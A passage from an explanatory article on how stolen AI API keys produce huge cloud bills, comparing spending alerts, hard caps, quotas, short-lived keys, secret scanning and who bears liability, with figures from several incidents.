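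The lack of confirmed sabotage doesn't prove that it is rare, because a victim usually sees only the traffic and cannot tell whether the sender wanted the answers. A slow attack of the kind Kelly and colleagues described would look like commercial success, and a small company might shut down without learning the cause. Still, stolen keys account for all three large bills above, so a company with a limited security budget should probably protect its keys first.

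### Alerts, caps and outages

An alert notifies the customer when spending passes a set amount, while a hard cap stops the service. Tom's Hardware reports that Google's main cloud platform offered budget alerts, and that developers using Google AI Studio could limit requests per minute or per day. One of the Mexican developers wanted a spending cap for each API and an automatic freeze when use became abnormal. METR could not set any spending limit on the kind of key it lost.

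An alert helps only if it arrives in time and somebody acts on it. Cloud billing data can lag hours behind use. With a delay of eight hours, the Mexican company would have owed about $14,000 before the first alert, and the Jet Night victim would have owed nearly the whole $1 million. A company can track use much faster by counting tokens in its own gateway as requests come in. But a thief who has the provider's key can bypass the gateway, so the provider also needs to enforce a limit.

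Even a fast cap can allow some overspending. In the example of one long request per second, a reply of 30,000 tokens takes about 1,000 seconds at 30 tokens per second, so 1,000 requests are running at any time. If the system counts the cost of a reply only when it finishes, the requests still running will add another $480 after the total reaches the cap. The system can avoid this by reserving the highest possible cost of each request in advance, as providers can do with token limits.

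A hard spending cap limits the victim's bill, but an attack that reaches the cap causes an outage. With a cap of $1,000 a day, the attack in the example would use up the budget in 35 minutes, and the application would then refuse everyone until the next day. In 2021, Kelly and colleagues made the same objection to limits on serverless functions. An attacker who wants to hurt the owner can still do so, with far fewer requests.

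For most small companies, a day offline is much better than a bill of $41,472. A hospital or a large online shop might decide otherwise. Any of them can limit the outage by giving each application its own spending cap, so that an attack on the public chatbot doesn't also shut down the tool that employees use. A cap for each user protects the other users, at least until the attacker opens more accounts. OWASP recommends designing applications to keep some functions working under heavy load. For example, an application that has spent most of its budget could switch to a model at a tenth of the price, which would make the remaining money last ten times as long.

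Prepaid credit works like a hard cap, because the thief can spend only what is in the account, unless the customer has turned on automatic top-ups.

Quotas also limit spending, but the limit may be very high. In 2024, Brucato calculated the most a thief could spend on Anthropic's Claude 2 through Amazon. At an average price of $16 per million tokens and a quota of 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four regions, the bill would reach $46,080 a day. Brucato didn't report an actual bill of this size. Using the whole quota would also have locked the victim out of the model. A company that needs only a hundredth of its quota can ask for a lower one, but an intruder with enough control of the account can raise it again, as the GPU thief in Google's report did.

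### Limiting what a stolen key can do

Many API keys work until somebody cancels them. According to IT Brew, Dan Moore of the login-software company FusionAuth recommends short-lived credentials that give access only to the model a program needs. Thieves then can't use an expired key they find in an old file, or run an expensive model with a key stolen for a cheap one.

Expiring keys offer less protection against a thief who spends quickly or still has access to the system. At the rate of spending in the Jet Night case, a key that lasts an hour could still cost its owner over $120,000. The METR attacker set up permanent access to the researcher's server and could have collected each new key as it arrived. Short-lived keys therefore also need a spending limit.

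Secret scanning means searching code and files for keys before an attacker finds them. It works best before publication, since a thief may use an exposed key within minutes. Attackers use the same tools. The criminal who searched 1.8 million Android apps used TruffleHog, a scanner that many companies run on their own code. Providers can help by cancelling any key that turns up in public. Techzine reports that Google now detects leaked keys and blocks their access to Gemini.

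Developers of public apps can keep the key on their own server, so nobody can extract it from the app. The app sends requests to that server, which checks the user and forwards each request to the model. An attacker may still abuse the server if it lets each user make unlimited requests.

Mandiant's first recommendation is to watch for changes to AI accounts and services. If a company doesn't use a particular model, an alert that somebody has turned it on could arrive before the first expensive request. After its own incident, METR began reviewing the security of applications before researchers put them online, reduced the number of false alerts and added spending alerts where the provider allowed them.

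### Who is liable for the bill

Google told the Mexican developers that under its "shared responsibility" model, Google secures the cloud and customers protect their own credentials. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that Google had not offered to reduce the bill at that point. The developers said that paying even a third of it could bankrupt them.

Providers take this position because they can't see how a customer stores a key and have already spent computing power on the thief's requests. If they refunded every disputed charge, dishonest customers could also use a model heavily and then claim that somebody had stolen their key.

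The rule is harder to defend when the provider helped cause the leak. A developer who published a Maps key on Google's advice could hardly have known that it would later give access to a paid AI service. Some Reddit users suspected this had happened to the Mexican company, but nobody has confirmed it.

The provider is also better placed to stop the loss. It can see a 7,000-fold jump in spending as it happens, while the customer may have to wait for billing data. Okta's *signing in without actually signing in* reports that some AI providers now detect this kind of abuse, log the affected customers out and remove their payment cards to limit the damage. A provider that offers a hard cap can fairly say that customers who turned it off accepted the risk, but a provider that offers only alerts has a much weaker case for charging the full amount, because even a careful customer could not have stopped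 the bill from growing.
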